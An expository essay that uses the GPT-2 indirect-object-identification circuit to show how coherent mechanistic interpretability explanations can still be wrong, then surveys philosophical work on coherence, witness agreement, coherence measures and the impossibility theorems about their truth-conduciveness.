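# Why a coherent mechanistic explanation of a model may still be wrong

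## What is a mechanistic explanation, and how can a coherent one be wrong?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks work internally. Training adjusts a network's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs are good. The procedure the network then uses to complete a line of text is encoded in those numbers rather than written by a person, and researchers try to recover it. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes.

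*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation to be valid. The explanation must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace a continuous causal chain from cause to behaviour, and yield predictions that could turn out false. An explanation that meets all four conditions can still misdescribe the computation, even if it is coherent, meaning that its claims agree with and support one another.

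### Transformers and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and holds a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream begins as a representation of the token and its place in the text, and a series of layers then adds to it. Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" computed there with a "key" computed at every position up to that point, and turns the matches into weights. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then adds a transformed copy of what those positions hold to the stream at the current position. MLPs work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts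 the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given input. Every component writes to the same stream and later components read from it, so a transformer is in effect a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each component to the later ones. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a causal graph in which the components stand between the input and the output. To measure how much a component matters, researchers set its activation to a different value and record how much the output changes. A circuit is a subset of the graph's components and connections said to carry out a particular task.

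Ablation, the usual tool for finding and testing circuits, replaces activations during a run to remove the information they carry. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average over many inputs, or its activation on a different input (resampling). Using an average removes only the information that varies among the averaged inputs. If those inputs have the same grammar but different names, it removes information about the names and keeps information about the grammar. If ablating a component impairs a behaviour, that is evidence that the component contributed to it. If the behaviour survives when everything outside a circuit is ablated, that is evidence that the circuit is sufficient to produce it.

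### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". John is the subject and appears twice, and Mary is the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the circuit found for this task the most studied one in any language model.

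Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the name that remains. They attributed this algorithm to 26 attention heads in seven groups. To find these heads, they started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for earlier heads that affected the ones they had already found.

| Group of heads | Position where it acts | Role in the explanation |
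|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | "and", just after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto the next token |
| Duplicate Token Heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction Heads | The second "John" | Attend to "and", and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | "for", the last token | Attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers' attention away from both "John"s |
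| Name Mover Heads | "for" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | "for" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | "for" | Copy the name if the Name Movers are out of action |

An explanation of this kind has two parts, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call the "where" and the "what". The "where" is the set of components, here the 26 heads and their positions. The "what" is the algorithm, here the three steps. A mapping joins the two by assigning activations to values of the algorithm's variables. For instance, a pattern in the Duplicate Token Heads' output might stand for "this name is a repeat". Méloux and colleagues ask that the mapping be consistent. Letting the network compute its next step and then translating the activations into the algorithm's terms should give the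 same result as translating first and then taking the algorithm's next step. Researchers can look for either part first. Wang and colleagues located the heads and then interpreted them, while others begin with a candidate algorithm and search the network for it.

### What "coherent" can mean

The IOI explanation is coherent in more than one sense, and the senses need separating because different evidence bears on each.

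The explanation is coherent because its parts form a sensible algorithm. The Duplicate Token Heads produce a signal that the S-Inhibition Heads need, and these produce one that the Name Movers need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's closest term is consistency, the absence of logical contradiction. Consistency is a weaker requirement, because a list of roles could be free of contradiction and still not form a procedure that names Mary.

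An account may also be coherent because several kinds of evidence support it. For the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. The heads' attention patterns supported the same account, with an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and so did their parameters. When the researchers calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure something close to this with what they call co-explanation, the logarithm of P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E), where E is the explanation and the x's are the observations. The value is positive when, given the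 explanation, the observations are more probable together than they would be if they were independent.

Finally, an account may fit what is known of other models. Researchers had described induction heads before anyone looked for the IOI circuit, so finding them there was reassuring. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the comparison to six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Each had a "core", a subspace of the activations that could be used to reverse the model's choice of name. But while removing the core at the subject's second mention was enough to bring GPT-2 small close to chance, the other five models, at comparable settings, also required removing the core at the final position. Familiarity can also mislead about a component's role. In earlier work, induction heads predict the next token by continuing a repeated pattern, whereas in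 the IOI circuit, according to Wang and colleagues, they pass the position of the first "John" to later heads.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard explanatory virtues as reliable indicators of truth. The IOI explanation gives some reason for caution, because it has remained coherent in all these senses even though other researchers later found fault with several of its claims.

### Four kinds of error

An explanation can assign a job to a component that does not do it. Researchers have also described an IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and labelled head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6, counting from zero) a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to analyse circuits, and its experiments did not consistently show the head attending to the previous token. They then ran the head on 150 examples of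 general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This makes the label doubtful as a general description of the head, though it may still be right for IOI sentences, since the 150 examples were not from the IOI task.

An explanation can also identify the right components but the wrong algorithm. The Backup Name Movers got their name because they seemed to switch on after an ablation. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers, performance fell by only 5%. But deleting a signal compares only two conditions, signal present and signal absent, which is not enough to distinguish a switch from a steady response. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal by degrees. If a head switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the signal has weakened to some level and then rise. If it always opposes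 the signal in fixed proportion, its contribution should follow a straight line, E = own + γλ, where E is the contribution, λ the strength of the signal, "own" a constant and γ a fixed negative number. Of the ten heads in the IOI circuit that their intervention could reach, seven followed the line, all with negative γ. At least part of the apparent rescue was therefore existing opposition that shrank when the ablation removed the signal. The other three heads did not fit the line, so the result does not rule out backup behaviour altogether.

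Missing components are harder to notice, because what the account does include may be correct. GPT-2 small gets slightly under 1% of IOI sentences wrong, and in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the published circuit gets the same ones wrong. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, it matched over 99% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. On a fresh test set, restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure raised the share of reproduced errors to at most 41.3%, so the circuit's larger size does not explain the whole gain.

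Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing information about the original object with information from a sentence about a snack restored the right name. The three steps "find the names, remove the repeated one, output the other" don't involve the object. It is fair to reply that these steps describe how the model succeeds and that its failures are rare, but this narrows the claim. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they left the MLPs running and unexplained, although the model cannot do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer knocked out. They also reported sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

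An explanation can also be right only on the tested inputs. The three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, as when a remark such as "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time on such sentences. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences and reported that the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%, which they took as a successful use of their explanation. The rise shows that repetition affects the model's output, but a model that simply removed every repeated name would have no name left to output, and GPT-2 small was still right about three times in four.

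The circuit run by itself did better on these sentences than the full model, and Nainani and colleagues attributed this to how the circuit was tested. Ablating everything outside the circuit removed the paths through which the duplicate-detecting heads could have detected the second "Mary". Those heads could detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit suppressed "John" every time. In the full model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

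A description of a single head can be too narrow in the same way. On IOI sentences, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to, so Wang and colleagues called it a "Negative Name Mover" and speculated that it helps the model hedge. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined the head on ordinary web text and found that it suppresses all sorts of tokens, provided that earlier layers predict them and they have already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which can make "war" more likely. By their measure, this rule accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. The older description was accurate about names in IOI sentences but missed the general rule.

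### Faithful, plausible and high-scoring explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the network performs, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation can easily have one property without the other. They also argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the network would not have needed the explanation.

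An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against checking explanations against the correct answers to a task, because this brings in people's beliefs about what the model ought to do. They think faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough, and for which inputs.

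In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work of explaining a network into three steps, which are decomposing it, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. They complain that researchers have commonly treated the descriptions as conclusions before validating them.

Researchers often validate a circuit with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. Despite the name, a high score does not show that the explanation is faithful. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the model's average performance, but a smaller version without the Backup and Negative Name Movers did about as well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the published circuit scored 0.956, where 1 is a perfect match, but failed to reproduce most of the model's errors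 under the same ablation. Miller and colleagues showed that the score also depends on how researchers choose to ablate, and Méloux and colleagues found tiny networks in which several incompatible explanations passed the same tests perfectly. The score is also calculated from the "where" alone, not the role descriptions, so swapping the labels of the Induction Heads and the Name Movers would leave the IOI circuit's score unchanged.

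## Can agreement among pieces of evidence show that a claim is true?

Wang and colleagues supported their account of the Name Mover Heads with ablations, attention patterns and parameters. The account is persuasive partly because these pieces of evidence agree. Philosophers have long asked how strongly such agreement supports a claim, usually using witnesses rather than experiments as their example. In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by cohering with one another. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs, and that the rest depend on these.

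The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that a system of beliefs could be coherent without any contact with the world, because coherence is a relation among beliefs. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of a well-composed novel, which may be more coherent than reality but is usually not true. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system, there could be equally coherent systems that contradict it. At most one of these systems is wholly true, and coherence can't be used to tell which.

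Most coherentists answer by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations and memories. This leaves the narrower question of how much coherence adds to reports that already have some source.

### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report alone might do little to confirm the story, which might also be improbable to begin with. But there are so many false stories to tell that two witnesses would hardly ever choose the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles. He concluded that the witnesses' agreement makes their story highly probable.

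A small calculation supports him. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable stories, and each witness tells the true one only 10% of the time and otherwise picks a false one at random. A story told by one witness has a 0.1 probability of being true. If a second witness independently tells the same story, the probability rises to 0.925.

Lewis added the condition that each witness must have some credibility, however slight, because agreement among reports with none would prove nothing. In 1985 Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, rejected this condition. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no report deserves any belief by itself. This mattered to BonJour because a coherentist who admits that beliefs need some credibility before coherence can help them has accepted a weak form of foundationalism.

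### Why worthless reports stay worthless

The dispute can be put in terms of probability. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. P(A) is the probability of A before any report, and P(A | E₁) is its probability given the first report. The reports are conditionally independent if, given the truth or falsity of A, neither tells anything further about the other:

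P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).

Two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, are individually worthless as support for a claim A if P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A). BonJour's position requires that P(A | E₁, E₂) can still be greater than P(A).

It can't. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for witnesses who make the same claim, and Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who make different claims, for instance that Robert has a gun and that Robert is a professional criminal. The simpler case starts from Bayes' theorem:

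P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A) × P(E₁, E₂ | A) / P(E₁, E₂).

The reports are conditionally independent, so P(E₁, E₂ | A) equals P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A). A report that leaves the probability of A unchanged must be equally probable whether A is true or false, so this product equals P(E₁) × P(E₂). The same holds if A is false, so P(E₁, E₂) also equals P(E₁) × P(E₂). The two products cancel in Bayes' theorem, so P(A | E₁, E₂) equals P(A).

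*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, one of them Smith, who each have a probability of 0.1 of being the criminal. The odds that Smith did it are 1 to 9. A report's likelihood ratio is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, and each conditionally independent report multiplies the odds by its ratio. Suppose a witness names the real criminal with probability 2/11 and each of the other suspects with probability 1/11. That witness's report has a ratio of 2. If one such witness names Smith, the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability 0.18. A second raises the odds to 4 to 9 and the probability to about 0.31, and after ten the probability is 0.99. A witness who picks a name at random has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 0.1 however many such witnesses name Smith.

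This also shows where the marble comparison can mislead. Two witnesses who pick names at random will both name Smith only once in a hundred times, whether or not Smith is guilty. Their agreement is improbable, but it isn't evidence of guilt, because agreement supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false.

Even when reports are conditionally independent, one report can make the next more likely to agree. With a ratio of 2, if the first witness names Smith, the probability that the second will do so rises from 0.1 to 0.107, but only because Smith is now more likely to be guilty. Conditional independence rules out any other connection between the reports. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann imagine three sources in a murder case, who report that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and that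 the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but the fit is weak evidence that they are true if the sources conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

Dependence can be partial. Suppose the second witness in the Smith case repeats the first witness's answer half the time and otherwise reports independently. Their agreement then brings the probability to 0.19, barely more than the first report did alone.

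At the other extreme, if a witness is infallible, the claim is certain and agreement adds nothing. Coherence can therefore help only with reports that are partially reliable, which for Olsson means that 1 > P(A | E) > P(A). Lewis was right that coherence can amplify credibility but can't create it. He also thought that a report's initial credibility did not need to be known, so long as it was positive, and Olsson argues that this was expecting too much. We can't tell how probable a story is from its coherence alone. Two witnesses who name Smith agree perfectly whatever their reliability, but the resulting probability is 0.31 if their likelihood ratios are 2 and 0.9 if they are 9.

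### Objections to the proof's conditions

A coherentist can accept the mathematics but deny that the conditions express what BonJour meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Roche interprets BonJour as requiring only that a single report leave the claim as likely to be true as false, with P(A | E) = 0.5. On that reading, agreement among reports can make the claim more likely. In the Smith case, though, such a report has already raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, so it would be odd to call it worthless.

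Huemer later concluded that the 1997 argument was mistaken, for a different reason. Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of a 2011 paper, points out that the independence condition was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other. A weaker condition would also exclude them. It requires only that, if A is false, the first witness's asserting A does not make the second more likely to assert it. Reports that are worthless individually can then be useful together. Suppose each witness names Smith half the time, whether or not Smith is guilty. If Smith is guilty, the witnesses answer independently, so both name Smith 25% of the time. If Smith is innocent, their answers tend to differ, and both name Smith only 10% of the time. One report naming Smith leaves the probability of guilt at 0.1, but two raise it to 0.22.

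Huemer also found the awkward consequence that joint silence can be evidence of guilt. In this example, both witnesses fail to name Smith 25% of the time if Smith is guilty and 10% of the time if not, so their silence also raises the probability of guilt to 0.22. Something similar happens whenever individually worthless reports become useful together. To avoid this, Huemer reinterprets "worthless" to mean that a report has no effect when the other witness does not back it up: P(A | E₁, not-E₂) = P(A), and likewise with the witnesses exchanged. Under some probability distributions that satisfy this condition, agreement still raises the probability of A but joint silence does not.

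But under Huemer's revised conditions, each report does have some credibility in the sense that Lewis and Olsson had in mind, which is most of what Lewis asked for. Suppose someone has heard the first witness but doesn't yet know what the second will say. If the second agrees, the probability of A will be above P(A), and if not, it will equal P(A). The present probability is a weighted average of the two, so it is already above P(A).

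A more radical reply is to give up the probabilistic framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ted Poston's argument that BonJour's view fails only within that framework and need not fail in Paul Thagard's theory, where claims cohere by explaining one another. Thagard's theory gives observations some acceptability of their own, so it is not pure coherentism either. Huemer does not find coherentism plausible, even though he defends it against the proof.

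### Measuring coherence

Witnesses sometimes say exactly the same thing, but evidence more often agrees only in part. To ask whether more coherent claims are more likely to be true, we need a way to compare degrees of coherence. A coherence measure is a formula that calculates how coherent a set of claims is from their probabilities alone.

The probability that all the claims are true might seem a natural choice, but it fails a simple test. If two witnesses both name Smith, the probability that both are right is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if one says "Smith or Jones" and the other "Smith or Brown", although these two agree less well. David Glass and Olsson independently proposed dividing by the probability that at least one claim is true:

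Glass–Olsson measure = P(A and B) / P(A or B).

This measures overlap. It is 0 when the claims cannot both be true and 1 when they coincide. Tomoji Shogenji had earlier proposed dividing by what the joint probability would be if the claims were independent:

Shogenji measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

Here 1 is the neutral value, higher values mean that the claims support each other, and there is no upper limit. For a crime with ten equally likely suspects the two measures give these results:

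| First witness | Second witness | Glass–Olsson | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Smith | 1 | 10 |
| Smith, Jones or Brown | Smith, Jones or Brown | 1 | 3.3 |
| Smith | Smith or Jones | 0.5 | 5 |
| Smith, Jones or Brown | Smith, Green or White | 0.2 | 1.1 |

When both witnesses name the same three suspects, they agree as fully as if both had named only Smith, so the Glass–Olsson measure is 1 in either case. The Shogenji measure is three times higher when they name only Smith, because such specific agreement is less expected. The measures can also rank pairs in opposite orders, as in the second and third rows. Olsson doubted that intuition could decide between them, and later work has used both. One way to reconcile them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Olsson, is to treat the Glass–Olsson measure as showing how far the claims agree and the Shogenji measure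 as showing how striking their agreement is. If a third witness also names Smith, the Glass–Olsson measure stays at 1, while the Shogenji measure rises from 10 to 100.

Branden Fitelson's 2003 measure averages how strongly the claims in a set confirm one another, counting groups of claims as well as single ones. It is 0 for independent claims and reaches its maximum when all the claims are logically equivalent and consistent. It therefore gives the first two rows of the table the same score, as the Glass–Olsson measure does. Philosophers have proposed several other measures and have not agreed on one.

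### Can a more coherent set be less probable?

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence is no guide to truth, however one measures it. In their example, which Merricks (1995) quotes in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness places Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness saw. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but there are more of them, so more could be false.

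A simpler version concerns a pet called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Hartmann and Trpin (2024), in *A New Posterior Probability-Based Measure of Coherence*, supply probabilities for the case. A pet has about a 50% chance of being a bird and about a 50% chance of being unable to fly, but only about a 1% chance of being both. Nearly all the flightless birds are penguins, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the pet is an ostrich. With these figures, adding the penguin claim raises the Shogenji measure from 0.04 to 4. The probability that all the claims are true falls slightly, from 0.010001 to 0.01, because a flightless bird could be an ostrich instead of a penguin. Adding a claim can never raise this joint probability, and lowers it unless the earlier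 claims already guarantee the new one.

Adding the penguin claim in the Tweety case does not raise the Glass–Olsson measure. Adding a claim never can, because it cannot increase the fraction's numerator or decrease its denominator. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, treat this as a serious fault, because the penguin claim plainly makes the story more coherent.

In 2002, Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that Klein and Warfield had compared the wrong probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the larger set comes with an additional report, and a fair comparison must take account of all the reports. It would compare the probability of the two claims given Jane's and Carl's reports with the probability of the three claims given Jane's, Carl's and Rick's.

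Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, give a formula for this. If n sources are conditionally independent and equally reliable, then

P(all n claims true | all n reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ),

where aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false, and x is the probability of a report if its claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. For likelihood ratios of 2, x is ½. Two witnesses who name Smith give 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/4), or 0.31, as before. In the Tweety case, leaving out the ostrich's negligible contribution, the results are:

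- two claims: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.98/2 + 0.01/4) = 0.020
- three claims: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.98/4 + 0.01/8) = 0.039

So the larger set is about twice as probable as the smaller one. Before Rick's report, the main rival possibility was that exactly one of Jane and Carl was wrong. That possibility now requires two mistakes instead of one, because if either of them is wrong, Tweety is not a penguin and Rick is wrong too.

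The reply shows that Klein and Warfield's inference fails, but not that more coherent sets are always more probable. Suppose instead that only half of the flightless birds are penguins. Adding the penguin claim still raises the Shogenji measure from 0.04 to 4, but the probability that all the claims are true, given the reports, falls from 0.0199 to 0.0197.

Merricks answered Klein and Warfield differently, by judging beliefs one at a time. He argued that people want true beliefs, and that someone who aimed only for a set free of error would do best to believe almost nothing. This matters in the altered Tweety case, where the whole set becomes slightly less probable but the probability that Tweety is a bird rises from 0.507 to 0.512, and the probability that Tweety cannot fly also rises. An explanatory claim can therefore support each of the older claims even though the enlarged set is less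 likely to be entirely true than the original set was.

Most later work has nevertheless followed Olsson in asking how probable the whole set of claims is, given the reports. Comparisons must also hold other things equal, since a less coherent story may be more probable because more reliable witnesses told it. Olsson holds the witnesses' reliability and independence fixed. Shogenji wanted to fix the product of the claims' individual probabilities as well, but Olsson objects that this product is the denominator of Shogenji's coherence measure, so fixing it limits how coherent the claims can be. For example, if two claims have a product of 0.9, the measure cannot exceed 1.11.

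Olsson also allows the number of claims to vary, and this is enough to defeat the Glass–Olsson measure. If two witnesses to a throw of a die both report a one, the measure is 1. If 99 witnesses report a one and another reports "a one or a two", it is only 0.5, but the second group gives far better reason to believe that the die showed a one. The impossibility theorems that followed concern whether any measure could do better by this standard:

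A coherence measure is truth-conducive if, whenever one set of claims scores higher on it than another, the claims in the first set are more likely to all be true, given a report of each, than the claims in the second set are, given a report of each. This definition assumes that the reports are conditionally independent and partially reliable, and equally reliable in both sets.

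## What do the impossibility results about coherence prove?

Two theorems, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann and the other by Olsson, seem to show that no useful coherence measure is truth-conducive. Both theorems assume the conditions in the definition of truth-conduciveness, which favour coherence: the sources are conditionally independent, partially reliable, and equally reliable in the two cases being compared.

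Neither theorem depends on a particular formula for coherence. Since every coherence measure uses only the probabilities of the claims, changing how reliable the sources are doesn't change a set's coherence. The proofs then describe pairs of cases in which the reliability of the sources determines which case's claims are more probable.

### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) treat a source like a medical test. It reports a claim with probability p if the claim is true (the true-positive rate) and with a lower probability q if the claim is false (the false-positive rate). The ratio x = q/p is lower for more reliable sources.

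Suppose three sources each report a different claim. Because the reports are conditionally independent, the probability of receiving all three is p³ if every claim is true and p²q if one is false, so each false claim multiplies it by x. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability that all three claims are true, with aᵢ again standing for the prior probability that exactly i of them are false:

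a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets, S and S′, with these probabilities:

| Set | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Posterior at x = 0.1 | At x = 0.2 | At x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| S′ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The numerators are the same, and the denominator for S minus the denominator for S′ is 0.1x(1 − x)(1 − 5x). This difference is positive when x is below 0.2 and negative when x is above it, so S′ is more probable if the sources are good and S is more probable if they are poor.

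With good sources, the main alternative to all three claims being true is that one source has made a mistake. This alternative has a higher prior probability in S (0.3) than in S′ (0.2). With poorer sources, two mistakes become more likely, and S′ does worse because the prior probability that exactly two of its claims are false is 0.7. In S, the alternative with the highest prior probability is that all three claims are false, but that would require three mistakes.

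If a measure ranks S as more coherent, the more coherent set is less probable at x = 0.1. If it ranks S′ higher, the same thing happens at x = 0.5. The Glass–Olsson measure, for instance, is 0.11 for S and 0.05 for S′. If the claims within each set are equally probable, the Shogenji measure is 2.2 for S and 0.7 for S′. Both measures therefore rank the less probable set as more coherent when the sources are good.

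The prior probability that all the claims are true, a₀, is the same for both sets, so a difference in initial plausibility can't explain the reversal. Holding a₀ fixed prevents reversals between sets of two claims, because the denominators then differ by (a₁ − a₁′)(x − x²), which has the same sign at every level of reliability. With three claims, a set can be partly wrong in two ways, with either one or two claims false, and that is enough for the order to change. Bovens and Hartmann also give a method for constructing such reversals in larger sets.

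Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, describe a case where intuition more clearly favours one set of claims over another. One set says that this chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. The other says that this bird is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. The claims about the bird support one another, while the others are unrelated. Yet when they assign probabilities that give both sets the same prior, the unrelated claims end up more probable at some levels of reliability.

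### Olsson's theorem

Olsson's proof in *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005) uses what looks like the easiest case for coherence, in which two witnesses report the same claim, H. Nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are. Each has a probability r of being a truth-teller, who asserts H if and only if it is true. Otherwise the witness is a randomiser, who asserts H with probability h, the prior probability of H, whether or not it is true.

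If H is true, a witness asserts it with probability r + (1 − r)h. If H is false, only a randomiser will assert it, so the probability is (1 − r)h. Putting these into Bayes' theorem and simplifying gives

P(H | both reports) = (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

Take the crime with ten equally likely suspects. Two witnesses might both say "Smith", which has a prior of 0.1, or both say "Smith, Jones or Brown", which has a prior of 0.3:

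| Both witnesses say | Shogenji measure | Posterior if r = 0.1 | Posterior if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smith" | 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| "Smith, Jones or Brown" | 3.3 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

A more specific claim is less probable to begin with, but two witnesses who answer at random are also less likely to agree on it, so agreement is better evidence that the witnesses are truth-tellers. The second effect outweighs the first when truth-tellers are common, but not when they are rare.

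As h increases from 0 to 1, the posterior first falls and then rises, with its lowest point at h = r/(1 + r). Olsson uses this to prove the result for every measure. If two reporters make the same claim, a coherence measure can depend only on h. Suppose it gives different scores to two values of h below ½. Olsson can choose r small enough to put the lowest point below both values, so that the larger h has the higher posterior, or large enough to put it above both, so that the smaller h does. Whichever value the measure scores higher, one of these choices is a counterexample. A second step extends the argument to values of ½ and above.

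The only measures not ruled out give the same score whenever two witnesses agree completely. Olsson calls such a measure uninformative in this situation. The Glass–Olsson measure is an example. It is always 1 when witnesses agree completely, so it can't help anyone choose between the two rows of the table.

### What each theorem holds fixed

The theorems are logically independent, and each leaves open a possibility that the other excludes.

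| | Bovens and Hartmann | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Three different claims | The same claim twice |
| Reliability | A fixed ratio x, which the reports do not change | A fixed initial probability r, which agreement raises |
| Prior probability that all the claims are true | Equal in the two sets | Different |
| Measures that escape the proof | Those that score S and S′ equally | Those that score all complete agreement equally |

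The two models treat reliability differently, and this affects whether reversals occur. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the posterior for two reports of the same claim is h / (h + (1 − h)x²). For a fixed x, this always rises with h, so there are no reversals, although the Shogenji measure still gives the wrong order. In Olsson's model, fixing r does not fix x. With r = 0.1, x is 0.47 for reports of "Smith" and 0.73 for reports of "Smith, Jones or Brown".

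Meijs and Douven reasonably object that the results depend on how one defines reliability. They also report that Meijs found a definition under which sets with equal priors never reverse order, though they do not claim it is a satisfactory account of reliability. Olsson's defence is that Lewis was interested in witnesses whose reliability is unknown and open to revision, and a fixed x does not represent them.

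### Can a measure avoid the problem with ties?

Bovens and Hartmann require that if one set is at least as coherent as another, it is also at least as probable. This implies that equally coherent sets are equally probable, and Meijs and Douven see no reason for a coherentist to accept that. If a measure gives S and S′ the same score, neither is more coherent, so a difference in their probability doesn't show that the measure is wrong. Olsson makes the same point and suggests treating all such cases as ties.

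Ties between some sets force ties between others. Consider a third set, D, with probabilities (0.05, 0.25, 0.05, 0.65). D is more probable than S at every level of reliability, because some of the probability that one or two claims are false has moved to all three being false. But the order of D and S′ reverses at x = 1/12, so they must tie. S and S′ must also tie, and since a coherence score is a number, D and S then have the same score, even though D is always more probable. Small shifts of probability that cause reversals can add up to a shift in any direction. Chains of ties therefore connect all sets of three claims that have the same prior and in which exactly one, exactly two or all three claims could be false. A measure that relies on ties to remain truth-conducive can't distinguish between any of these sets.

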